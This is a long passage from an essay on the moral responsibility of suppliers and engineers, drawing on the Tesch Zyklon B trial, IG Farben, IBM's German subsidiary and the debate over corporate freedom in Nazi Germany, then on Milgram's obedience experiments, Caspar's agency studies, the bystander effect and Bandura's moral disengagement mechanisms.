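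Tesch's own statements did not help his defence. In his sworn statement he denied knowing about the "huge deliveries" to Auschwitz at all, but in court he said he had not thought them very high, because the camp was large and administered others. Drosihn said he had told Tesch about seeing things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity, but Tesch denied being told.

Weinbacher's lawyer had a good answer to the argument based on the quantity of gas sold. Killing people takes much less prussic acid than killing insects, so the gas needed to murder even a million people would have been too small a part of a normal order for anyone to notice. The size of an order was therefore poor evidence for or against murder, and what Tesch had learned in Berlin mattered much more than what he could have worked out from his accounts.

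Tesch's lawyer also made a legal argument based on dual use. He said Tesch was accused only of supplying the means of killing, which would be a war crime only if those means were necessarily intended to kill human beings. A material with legitimate uses, he argued, did not meet that condition. He told the court that even if Tesch had known something, the law would not make him guilty. The prosecutor argued that anyone who knowingly supplied a commodity to a branch of the state that was using it for mass murder was a war criminal.

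The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, so it must have rejected the dual-use argument. That was surely right. A product's legitimate use can explain why a supplier suspected nothing, but it does not excuse a supplier who knows about the harmful use. Otherwise, someone could lawfully sell a kitchen knife to a customer who had just said he planned to stab his wife.

### What the condemned men pleaded

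After the verdict, the lawyers asked for mercy. Tesch's lawyer said that if Tesch had known, he had consented only under enormous pressure from the SS. The lawyer also made the replaceability argument, that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means without Tesch, and called him an unimportant accessory.

Weinbacher's lawyer mentioned that his client had a wife and three children. He said that an employee might have thought the owner was responsible for how the gas was ultimately used. This is an example of what Bandura calls displacement of responsibility, in which people treat their own acts as the responsibility of whoever ordered or authorised them. The lawyer also claimed that if Weinbacher had refused to supply the gas, the SS would immediately have handed him over to the Gestapo, the secret police.

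None of this fits easily with the defence the two men gave under oath. A man who didn't know that the SS was gassing people can't also have kept supplying it out of fear. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, which is proper, but the pleas show what excuses were available rather than what Tesch and Weinbacher were thinking in 1942. The court sentenced both men to death, and the British authorities hanged them.

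The case against Weinbacher was much weaker than the case against Tesch. No witness had discussed the gassings with him, and he had written nothing about them. He admitted reading some of the travel reports, but said there were too many to read them all. The judge advocate told the court that the prosecution was relying on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". He also asked whether Weinbacher, who earned a commission on profits, would have constantly watched the figures for one of the firm's less profitable activities. Weinbacher quite possibly knew, but this is uncomfortably little evidence on which to hang someone.

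Weinbacher's lawyer compared him with Sehm and Biagini, fellow employees who had admitted to knowing something but had not been charged. Weinbacher had more power than they did. He was the firm's *Prokurist*, an officer with legal authority to act for the owner. All incoming orders went through him, and he ran the firm whenever Tesch was away. He could have turned down an order, while a bookkeeper who refused to enter a sale would only have caused some inconvenience.

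### The acquitted technician

Drosihn was a zoologist and the firm's senior gassing technician. He fumigated ships in Hamburg docks, advised on scientific questions and checked whether delousing chambers worked. That work took him into Sachsenhausen, Ravensbrück and Neuengamme, so he may have seen more of the camps than the other two accused. He denied having been to Auschwitz or having trained the SS. His salary was fairly small, and Zaun, not Drosihn, had power of attorney when Tesch and Weinbacher were both away.

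The judge advocate asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If Drosihn could not, the judge advocate said, nothing he knew about the gas's use could make him guilty. The court acquitted Drosihn.

Lord Wright, who chaired the War Crimes Commission, noted in his foreword to the reports that these courts gave no reasons for their verdicts. The officers may simply have doubted that Drosihn knew about the gassings. But the judge advocate's test is the best guide to the law they applied, and it matters to engineers because many of them have more knowledge of a product than authority over it.

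The test protects someone whose own work is separate from the crime. Repairing a delousing chamber did not help anyone commit murder, and working for the same firm as Weinbacher did not make Drosihn responsible for Weinbacher's sales. It would be harsh to hang a technician for not stopping shipments he had no authority over.

Drosihn's defence, that somebody else handled the orders, offers much less to an engineer whose own work is the contribution. If Drosihn had taught SS men how to gas prisoners, the teaching itself would have been a form of help, whoever handled the orders. The prosecutor alleged that Drosihn had instructed the SS, but the evidence was poor. Even Bahr, who had attended Tesch's course on prussic acid, said he had learned his method of killing from someone else. Prüfer and Schultze, whose own designs went into Birkenau, could hardly have used Drosihn's defence.

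"Influence" is also broader than "authority". A specialist with no right to sign contracts may still be able to hold up a delivery, because the customer needs the specialist's approval or the firm can't do the job without that person. A court that looked only at job titles would miss this. And if engineers treated the test as a guide to conduct, they would have a reason to stay out of meetings where someone might ask their opinion. A criminal court has to decide whom to punish, which leaves open whether Drosihn ought to have resigned or pressed his complaint about what he had seen.

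### The directors of IG Farben

The men furthest up the supply chain fared much better. In July 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg gave its judgment on the directors of IG Farben, three of whom had sat on the supervisory board of Degesch. It acquitted all three on the part of the charge that concerned Degesch's gas. The tribunal accepted that the SS had used the gas for mass murder, but it found no adequate proof that the three had known this or had influenced how Degesch was run. It refused to infer knowledge from the volume of production or from large shipments to the camps, because crowded and filthy camps plainly needed insecticide.

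Both courts required proof that the defendants knew how the gas was being used, but they differed in how readily they would infer that knowledge. The Hamburg court was willing to believe that a hands-on owner and his deputy knew what their biggest customers were doing, while the Nuremberg judges would not assume the same of directors who attended occasional board meetings. The distinction is reasonable, but unfortunately it means that people at the top of a supply chain, who usually decide what they are told, are safest when they are told nothing.

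The tribunal took a different approach to forced labour. IG Farben was building an enormous factory three miles east of Auschwitz, and according to Hayes, the conditions there killed nearly 25,000 Jewish prisoners. The company paid the SS some 20 million marks for the prisoners' work and never finished the plant. The directors pleaded necessity, arguing that the state had set production quotas and assigned the workers, and that refusal would have been dangerous. The tribunal accepted this for directors who had merely complied, but not for those who had gone beyond what the state required or had acted on their own initiative. It convicted five men of using slave labour and sentenced them to between six and eight years. Judge Paul Hebert dissented. He thought that the company had cooperated willingly and that necessity should not have excused the others.

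A person under real compulsion normally does only what is demanded. Initiative is therefore a useful test of compulsion, because it can be traced in the files. Prüfer's spare-time designs and Sander's patent proposal would have made it hard for either man to plead necessity.

In *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* (2009), Hayes argues that the company wanted to make synthetic rubber but would not have chosen Auschwitz as the site for its factory, or the pace of the project, without pressure from the state. It gave in because it feared losing a monopoly it had built through its own research. This was a form of pressure, but losing a monopoly is nowhere near a danger that could justify using slave labour.

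### IBM's German subsidiary

Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, leased out punch-card machines, which could sort and count people according to the holes in a card, and processed census data for the German state. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that this technology helped the Nazis identify Jews, deport them and allocate their labour, and that IBM's headquarters in New York knew enough to be complicit.

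Historians objected that Black had exaggerated how much IBM's managers in New York knew and how much the machines mattered. The police could find Jews through local registers, membership lists and denunciations, and most of the victims lived in Eastern Europe, where the killers seldom needed punch cards. The Jewish Book Council's *Profits and Persecution* (2025), a review of Hayes's recent book, reports his conclusion that IBM had no role in the Holocaust.

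The murders don't seem to have depended on the machines, but Dehomag did help a persecuting state count the people it was persecuting. Because Dehomag leased the machines instead of selling them, it still owned them and had to service them, so it had a continuing relationship with the customers who used them.

### Could a firm refuse?

Tesch, Weinbacher and the directors of IG Farben all claimed to have had little choice. But the economic historians Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, found that despite rationing and licences, German industrial firms "still had ample scope to devise their own production and investment profiles". Even for war-related projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms several types of contract. It did so partly because it believed that private owners with something to gain would run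 their factories more efficiently. If Buchheim and Scherner are right, a firm could usually turn down a government contract it disliked.

Hayes calls their main propositions half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred incentives to force, but he thinks a few spectacular uses of force were a warning to everyone else. The state forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company in 1933, made private companies finance a synthetic fuel producer in 1934, and in effect confiscated the Salzgitter iron ore fields in 1937. When the steel industry resisted that last seizure, Hermann Göring, who directed the rearmament economy, threatened its leaders with the laws against economic sabotage. During the war the regime also removed several chief executives, including the aircraft makers Willy Messerschmitt and Ernst Heinkel.

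Executives took the threats seriously in private. In October 1938 a group of coal and steel leaders met to discuss Göring's warning that he might appoint a commissioner with powers to seize whole sectors. A memorandum from the meeting, probably written by the steel chairman Ernst Poensgen, contains the statement that business "never has been in such danger as today". Buchheim and Scherner point out that such seizures became rare after 1938. Hayes is unpersuaded, and compares their point to saying that nobody need have feared nuclear weapons during the Cold War because nobody used them after 1945.

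Hayes thinks, however, that executives worried most about losing markets or specialised knowledge to a more cooperative rival, and usually less about nationalisation. IG Farben had learned of this risk in the 1930s, when it was slow to expand synthetic fibre production and the state helped to set up five regional competitors. In 1940 its managers similarly argued that it should join an aluminium scheme in occupied Norway because a state-owned company might otherwise take the opportunity.

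The regime could also hold back a company by not approving its requests. In early 1939 Degussa asked for permits and building materials for two new chemical plants. The responsible official, a former IG Farben employee, withheld them for three years, and Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in both products. Firms that depended on officials for building materials had good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

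Buchheim and Scherner replied in the same issue of the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin* (no. 45, Fall 2009), and Hayes added a rejoinder. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. They agree that firms considered profit when making decisions and that the state preferred to offer incentives. They disagree about how much fear shaped those decisions, and Hayes's argument is clearly stronger for large companies in coal, steel and chemicals. He concludes that businessmen kept their free will but lost some of their autonomy.

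But this debate is mostly about investment, such as whether to build a rubber plant and how fast, so it is not direct evidence of what happened to a company that declined to supply a concentration camp. The best evidence on that is Hayes's own 1998 lecture. From 1934 onwards Himmler, the head of the SS, tried to lease camp prisoners to industry, and every major company at first refused. Some held out until 1940 and many until 1943, and refusing evidently did not ruin them. They gave practical reasons rather than moral ones, and changed their minds when other workers had become scarce and competitors seemed likely to benefit.

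A case from the porcelain trade shows how much a firm's ability to resist Nazi demands depended on its competitors. In October 1933 Nazi Party representatives demanded that the Hutschenreuther company remove the Jews from its supervisory board. Its chairman, Franz Urbig, tried to persuade some of them to leave, but Eugen Schweisheimer objected strongly. Urbig decided not to force the issue as long as the main rival, Rosenthal, also had a board that the party disliked, because the party then had no real alternative supplier. By November 1934 Rosenthal had completed its purge. The party pressed Urbig again, and he removed all but one of the Jewish members. Each firm had some protection while the other held out, but the two do not seem to have coordinated their resistance.

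Hayes's book *Profits and Persecution* (2025), which has the same title as his lecture, extends the argument to about 120 of the largest German companies. In a 2026 review, the historian Kim Christian Priemel quotes its conclusion that executives took part from "a combination of self-interest" and "the force of circumstance". Executives asked for more forced labourers than the regime could provide, which is difficult to explain by fear alone. Priemel is surprised that the book leaves out Buchheim and Scherner's school, since he considers the school's findings compatible with Hayes's.

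Hayes's central claim in the book is that cooperation was rational for each firm at each step, provided that its managers ignored what happened to other people. According to another review, TracesOfWar's *Profits and Persecution*, one of his examples is Degesch. The company was already supplying Zyklon B to Sachsenhausen in 1940 for fumigating clothes. Supplying the camps further east that used it for murder was then a small step, which did not require anyone at the company to decide to enter a new line of business.

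### The firm's risk and the employee's

The punishments in Hayes's evidence fell mainly on companies and the people who ran them. TracesOfWar lists fines and the loss of contracts, patents or raw materials. The regime also prosecuted some executives, but treated them much less harshly than it treated the Jews. These penalties were serious, and a manager might sincerely have felt responsible for the jobs that depended on the firm. But a manager who accepted an order to avoid the penalties was putting market share above other people's lives.

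An employee's position was in some ways worse than a company's. A company could tell the SS that it had no spare capacity, but a worker who openly refused a task might lose his exemption from military service and be sent to the front, where he risked death. The Gestapo also ran "labour education camps" for people it accused of shirking, though most inmates were foreigners. The danger varied enormously from person to person, and Messing or Wiemokli could expect far less patience than Prüfer.

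The risk also depended on what the employee did. Quietly avoiding a job was much safer than telling people what it was for. Sehm kept written evidence of a state secret, and if the Gestapo had found it, he could not have explained it as a disagreement about working conditions. He and Pook had good reason to be afraid. But a technician who asked for other duties, or an agent who told the SS that supplies were short, would not necessarily have been in similar danger.

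Prüfer claimed that the Gestapo would certainly have killed him for refusing. Weinbacher's lawyer made nearly the same plea in Hamburg in the month that the Soviets arrested Prüfer, so suppliers' staff came up with this excuse independently. Neither man could point to anyone in his position who had been killed for refusing. The sanctions that Hayes documents against uncooperative industrialists, who had far more to withhold than an oven designer in Erfurt, stopped well short of execution. Prüfer was also about fifty when he designed the Birkenau ovens, too old to be an obvious candidate for the front.

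Openly refusing the SS on moral grounds in 1943 might have been dangerous, but Prüfer had safer choices. He could have stopped offering improvements, let the SS wait for its designs, or pressed the pay dispute over which he had already tried to resign. Any of these would most likely have led to a smaller commission and a worse standing with his employers.

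## Experiments on people who are one link in a chain, from 1961

Prüfer blamed fear of the Gestapo, and so did Weinbacher's lawyer. In August 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began a series of experiments in which a researcher told ordinary people to hurt a stranger and had no way of punishing them if they refused. Milgram had the Holocaust in mind, and in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) he compared the death camps' daily quotas of corpses with a factory's output of appliances.

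Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he told them was a study of memory. They included engineers, salesmen, postal clerks and labourers. Each man met a supposed second volunteer, who was an accountant working for Milgram, and a rigged draw made the accountant the "learner" and the recruit the "teacher". An experimenter in a grey technician's coat strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and pressed a switch after each wrong answer to give him an electric shock, which was fake. The machine had 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and the experimenter told the teacher to move up one switch after every mistake.

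At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". A teacher who still refused after the fourth prompt could stop, and he kept his $4.50 fee whatever he did.

Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1 per cent of people to go to the end. Of the 40 men, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh, so they were not indifferent.

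The psychologist Don Mixon thought the men had simply trusted the experimenter, who told them the shocks were painful but did no permanent damage. V. Lee Hamilton answered him well in a 1992 book review, which *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) quotes at length. Hamilton wrote that perhaps they did trust him, but they still gave the shocks. She thought they were less like soldiers ordered to shoot civilians than like employees who make an unsafe product and believe their company could not really be endangering its customers.

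### Milgram's variations

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets at Yale. In the version they treat as the baseline, the learner is in the next room and the teacher can hear him cry out. The other versions listed here each changed something about that arrangement:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
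|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Learner insists beforehand on being free to leave | 16 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 |
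| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Participants who only read out the questions were in much the same position as a component supplier. They did something the procedure needed, but an actor pressed the switches, and 37 of the 40 continued to the end. When similar participants, recruited in the same way, had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate themselves, only 12 of 40 continued to the end.

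These groups were small, and Milgram devised the versions as he went along, so comparing any two is risky. Haslam and colleagues therefore analysed 21 versions together. Of the 740 participants, 44 per cent went to the end, well below the famous 65 per cent. Obedience was reliably higher when the participant acted through somebody else, and lower when the learner was close by or fellow teachers refused. Moving from Yale to a shabby office in an industrial district made no reliable difference. But only one version tested indirect involvement and only one tested refusing colleagues, so each of those two findings depends on 40 people.

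### Passing on an order

In Australia, Kilham and Mann (1974) divided the teacher's job in two. A "transmitter" passed on the order to give a shock and an "executant" pressed the switch. Blass gives the results for 25 men and 25 women who worked as executants and took their orders from an actor they believed to be another volunteer. Ten of the men and four of the women went to the end, or 28 per cent overall, the lowest rate Blass found for any standard version of the experiment. The gap between men and women is odd, as none of the eight other replications Blass compared found one. An order relayed by an apparent equal may have been easier to refuse than one from the scientist in charge. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier experiments as showing that people who only pass on an order to hurt someone obey more readily than people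 who have to carry it out.

In *Administrative Obedience*, the Dutch psychologists Meeus and Raaijmakers (1986) moved the experiment into an office to study what they called psychological-administrative violence, which they considered typical of modern life. Participants had to disturb and criticise a job applicant, played by an actor, during a test that would decide whether the applicant got the job. There were 39 participants, aged 18 to 55, and 92 per cent of those who received the instruction carried it out, according to a set of student notes, GoConqr's *Meeus and Raaijmaker (1986)*. The result shows that most people will do this kind of harm when it is part of a procedure. The higher rate does not prove that office work makes people more obedient, because making someone lose out on a job is less alarming than giving a 450-volt shock.

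An unpublished experiment by Shelton (1982), which Blass also describes, put participants in the manager's position. Shelton had 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's work and answer questions about it. She then asked them to supervise a teacher who was giving shocks to a learner. The participants knew that the learner was acting, but not that the teacher was too. The teacher became anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains and pleaded with them to end the session. Twenty-two of the 24 kept ordering the teacher to continue up to 450 volts, apparently without noticing that they were obeying an experimenter too readily, like the people they had just read about.

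### What Caspar measured

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar uses real, mildly painful electric shocks that the volunteers have agreed to, so nobody needs to be deceived about the harm. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to shock the victim, and earned five cents for every shock. In the other, the commander told the agent whether to give a shock, and the commander and agent each earned five cents per shock.

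The researchers wanted to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action and its effects. People asked about this directly may give whatever answer sounds respectable, so the researchers used an indirect test. Each key press produced a tone after a fifth, a half or four-fifths of a second, and participants guessed the length of the delay. A delay tends to feel shorter to people who have acted voluntarily, so the researchers treated a longer guess as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

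Agents guessed 437 milliseconds on average when they had chosen freely and 487 when they were following orders, an effect of 0.73 standard deviations, which is moderate to large by the usual conventions in psychology. Commanders guessed 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they merely watched. Asked how responsible they had felt, participants answered 89 per cent as free agents, 81.5 per cent as commanders and 41 per cent as agents under orders. Commanders therefore accepted responsibility when asked, but by the indirect measure, their time estimates, they felt no more like the author of the shock than when they were watching. They had pressed no key, though, which could account for some of the result.

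The 2022 study by Caspar and colleagues added people in the middle of the chain. Participants lay in a brain scanner and sent instructions to a human or a robot that gave the shocks. When free to decide, they ordered about 24 shocks in 60 trials, with almost no difference between the human and the robot. When they had to relay the experimenter's instructions, they passed on about 25 of the 30 orders to give a shock. They rated their responsibility at 81 per cent when they commanded a human and 56 per cent when they relayed orders, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. Ten of the 40 participants refused to pass on at least some of the orders.

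In a second experiment, which used electrodes on the scalp, commanders and intermediaries showed no difference in their sense of agency. The scanner also showed no clear difference in how their brains responded to the victim's pain, though with only 23 usable sets of scans it could have detected only a large one. The intermediaries did respond less strongly than people in an earlier study who had freely chosen to give the shocks themselves.

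The relationship between the time estimates and behaviour is much less clear. In the 2018 experiment, the estimates did not predict whether someone would give more shocks as a commander than as an agent. Newer studies also have conflicting results on how refusing affects the sense of agency. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 comparison of civilians and officer cadets, participants had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (2026), some participants had a stronger one when they refused to give a shock. The drop under orders seems more dependable. Caspar's 2025 brain-imaging study found it in both civilians and officer cadets, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. Lawfare's *The Psychology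 of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of her 2024 book *Just Following Orders*, criticises her for reporting Milgram's 65 per cent but leaving out the variations. The omission matters because the variations are the part of his work most relevant to hers.

### The records and the replications

The psychologist Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, went through Milgram's archive and found that his published account simplified what had happened. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond the four prompts to keep participants going. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, although Milgram had written that nobody suspected the machine.

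These doubts most weaken the 65 per cent figure, since a man who thinks the victim is acting is not obeying an order to hurt anyone. They may also weaken comparisons between versions of the experiment, because Milgram's own notes suggest that people found some versions less convincing than others.

Nobody can ethically repeat the full experiment today. In 2009, Jerry Burger stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and reported obedience comparable to Milgram's. PsyPost reported in 2017 that 90 per cent of 80 participants in Poland pressed all ten switches. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes another replication, in which people obeyed a woman as readily as a man. Blass had already found no trend in obedience rates between 1963 and 1985. So Milgram's result was not peculiar to Americans in the early 1960s. But the modern versions end a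 third of the way up the scale, and nobody knows how many of these participants would have refused at higher voltages.

In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), half of the participants spent about eight minutes helping the learner memorise the material before the shocks began. Nine of these 40 refused to press all ten switches, compared with four of the 40 who had not taught him. The difference could easily be due to chance. But those who had taught him needed more prompts from the experimenter, which suggests that they were at least more reluctant.

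### Two explanations

Milgram thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. They feel responsible *to* the person in charge, but not *for* what that person tells them to do.

There are several problems with this. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* points out that some participants tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read it out. Someone acting only as an instrument would not do that. When Milgram asked participants to divide the responsibility, those who had gone to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. The fourth prompt, "You have no other choice", was the only one that was unmistakably an order, and the only one that never worked. Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram on the last two points. They argue that people who have just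 hurt someone may blame themselves afterwards in a way they did not at the time, and that the fourth prompt contradicted an assurance that participants could leave whenever they liked. They add that a polite request from a professor can sound like a command.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a different explanation, which they call engaged followership. (The Haslam of *Meta-Milgram* is Nick Haslam.) In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people do harm because they identify with an authority who presents it as worthwhile, not because they conform blindly. In Milgram's laboratory, the experimenter presented it as serving science. In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), they and Joanne Smith connect this with what they call creative followership, in which people look for ways to advance the goals they think their leaders have.

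They have some evidence for this, since obedience was higher in the versions of the experiment where outside raters thought participants would identify more with the experimenter. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged the experiment with actors and reported the same pattern. Direct tests have been less favorable. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told people that an online task would advance either neuroscience or social science. Those in the neuroscience group did more of the task in two studies, but not in a third. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) found that participants who were told the study was marketing research obeyed just as much as those who thought it was science. In the 2026 study with real shocks, people who identified strongly with the experimenter were no less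 likely to refuse.

Hollander and Turowetz studied what Milgram's participants said in interviews immediately after the experiment. According to The Psychologist, the two concluded that some participants had identified with the research, but that most had kept going for reasons other than a wish to serve science. Researchers who explained the participants' behavior as followership had instead relied on questionnaires that participants filled in weeks or months later, after Milgram had told them how valuable the research was.

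Neither explanation works very well for Milgram's own volunteers. Grzyb and Dolinski's alternative seems closer to the truth. In their account, the volunteers didn't want to hurt the learner or defy the experimenter to his face, and many found defying him harder.

Engaged followership explains a salaried engineer who volunteers improvements much better than the agentic state does. A person in an agentic state waits for instructions, but nobody had asked Fritz Sander for his four-storey oven. He guessed what the SS would want, which is almost exactly what Haslam and Reicher mean by creative followership. The theory needs some adjustment to fit him, though, because it suggests that he had adopted the aims of the SS. An engineer may care mostly about the furnace, the firm or getting the better of a colleague, and so be enthusiastic about the work without thinking its purpose is good.

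The support for this comes much more from Topf's files than from any laboratory. Milgram's participants gave almost no severe shocks unprompted. When he let them choose the level, one man in 40 went to the top. Caspar's experiments are closer to Prüfer's situation because she paid participants a sort of commission. In her 2018 study, agents who were under no orders chose to give about 29 of a possible 60 shocks, for less than €1.50 in total. The shocks were mild, and the women had all agreed to take a turn as the victim, so it would be unfair to call them cruel. Still, a small payment for each shock was enough to make people do without orders what Milgram's participants mostly did only when pressed.

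### What might make people stop

Seeing colleagues refuse had one of the largest effects in Milgram's research. When two fellow teachers refused in front of the participant, only one participant in ten went to the end. Haslam and Perry (2014) conclude that anyone facing a bully should "find allies, form alliances, and stick together". In a firm, this would mean that a refusal has to be visible. An engineer who quietly asks for another project, and tells only the manager why, cannot encourage anyone else to refuse.

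A modern experiment by Burger counts against this. In a version with a single defiant colleague, obedience did not fall significantly, as Miller notes in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*. One dissenter may be too few, or participants might have followed the example after 150 volts, where Burger's experiment ended. Until somebody tests this properly, it would be wise to expect two or three people refusing together to have more effect than one.

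Disagreement between experimenters was nearly as effective. When one told participants to continue and another told them to stop, only four of 20 went to the end. A safety officer who can openly tell staff to stop work, with the same authority as the project manager, might have a similar effect.

It also helps if people can stop without a confrontation. In a comparison of Milgram's versions cited by Grzyb and Dolinski, an average of 55 per cent of participants went to the end when stopping required a clash with the experimenter, and 11 per cent when it did not. The versions differed in other ways too, so this cannot explain the whole gap. But a firm could let employees decline to work on a contract without arguing with their manager, and it would cost very little to try.

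Conditions agreed in advance look less promising. When the learner said at the start that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted, 16 of the 40 participants still went on to 450 volts. In the baseline version 25 did, but in the combined analysis the effect could have been due to chance. Teaching staff about obedience also looks like an unpromising way to prevent harm, judging by Shelton's experiment.

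These findings come from sessions of about an hour, with strangers whom the participants never expected to see again. An engineer has months to think, talk to colleagues and find out more about the customer, which should make refusing easier. But the engineer also has a salary, a reputation and perhaps a family to support, and has usually done a lot of harmless work for the same employer before the troubling order arrives. Milgram's victim was also in the next room, where the participants could hear him, while the people harmed by a supplier's product may be in another country.

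The biggest difference is that a manager whose engineer refuses can give the work to somebody else. When one of Milgram's teachers refused, the session ended, because no other teacher was waiting to take over.

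## Moral disengagement and diffused responsibility, from 1968

An engineer who notices something wrong with an order often knows that several colleagues have seen it too. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested how that kind of knowledge affects people. They wanted to explain why, as the *New York Times* had reported, 38 people witnessed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and none telephoned the police. Later research has questioned this account.

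In the experiment, each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One belonged to a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

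| Witnesses, including the student | Reported it before the voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column comes from a formula in the paper, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that any one witness acts and n is the number of witnesses. If five witnesses decide independently, the chance that none of them acts is 0.69⁵, or about 0.16, so somebody would help in about 84 per cent of cases. Each student was much less likely to act when others were listening, but the victim was about as likely to get help in the end. The help came later, however. After 45 seconds, about half of the single witnesses had already helped, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so.

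The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to what they did. The results contradict them, so asking engineers whether they leave objections to their colleagues would probably not reveal much. (The groups were small, with 13 to 26 students in each, and 20 of the 65 students who filled in a checklist afterwards said it had crossed their minds that the seizure might be a fake.)

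Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues explain the weaker effect in dangerous situations by suggesting that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly.

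Bystanders intervene more often than the Genovese story suggests. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of about 16 bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, but the researchers counted even a calming gesture, so this figure is not the share of victims who were rescued. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by about 1.1. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers later camera studies, reports that bystanders calm a fight most successfully when several of them coordinate. It also reports that danger made no difference to whether people stepped in, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis.

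Unlike Darley and Latané's students, engineers at a supplier know their colleagues and can talk to them. But the harm may be harder to recognize than a street fight, because an order for atrocity infrastructure may look like any other order. Four senior men at Topf handled the memo about the fan for the "gas cellar". Each could have assumed that one of the others would raise the matter if necessary, though no document shows that any of them thought this way.

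### Bandura's eight mechanisms

While Darley and Latané studied people who failed to help, Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, focuses on people who do harm, especially how they continue to think well of themselves. In his theory, people mostly keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. But this self-condemnation has to be activated, and he describes eight ways to prevent that. The examples below imagine an engineer at the voice-recognition company whose model helps the police pick out dissidents on tapped telephone calls.

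| Mechanism | What it involves | What the engineer might think or do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presenting the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "Phone taps catch kidnappers." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Giving the harmful act a harmless name | Call the list of wanted dissidents "enrolled speakers" |
| Advantageous comparison | Comparing the act with something worse | "Our competitor sells them spyware." |
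| Displacement of responsibility | Treating the act as the responsibility of whoever ordered or authorised it | "The legal department approved this customer." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Feeling less responsible because many people share in the act | "Forty people built this, and I only did the noise filter." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignoring, playing down or disbelieving the harm | Never ask what happens to a caller after the system finds a match |
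| Dehumanisation | Ceasing to see the victims as people | Think of the callers only as audio samples |
| Attribution of blame | Holding the victims, or circumstances, responsible | "They should have known the police were listening." |

Bandura considers the first three, taken together, the most powerful. People who merely feel less responsible for a harmful project may still be uneasy about it, but those who believe it is worthwhile can be proud of it and try to do it well.

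Fritz Sander used at least two of these arguments when he appealed to wartime necessity and when he compared himself to an aircraft engineer. Bandura quotes a similar comparison by Terpil, an American arms dealer who had supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. Terpil doubted that the people at Dow Chemical had thought about the consequences of selling napalm, or felt any more responsible than he did. He described himself as "neutral, and commercial" and said he never wanted to know what his customers did with his goods.

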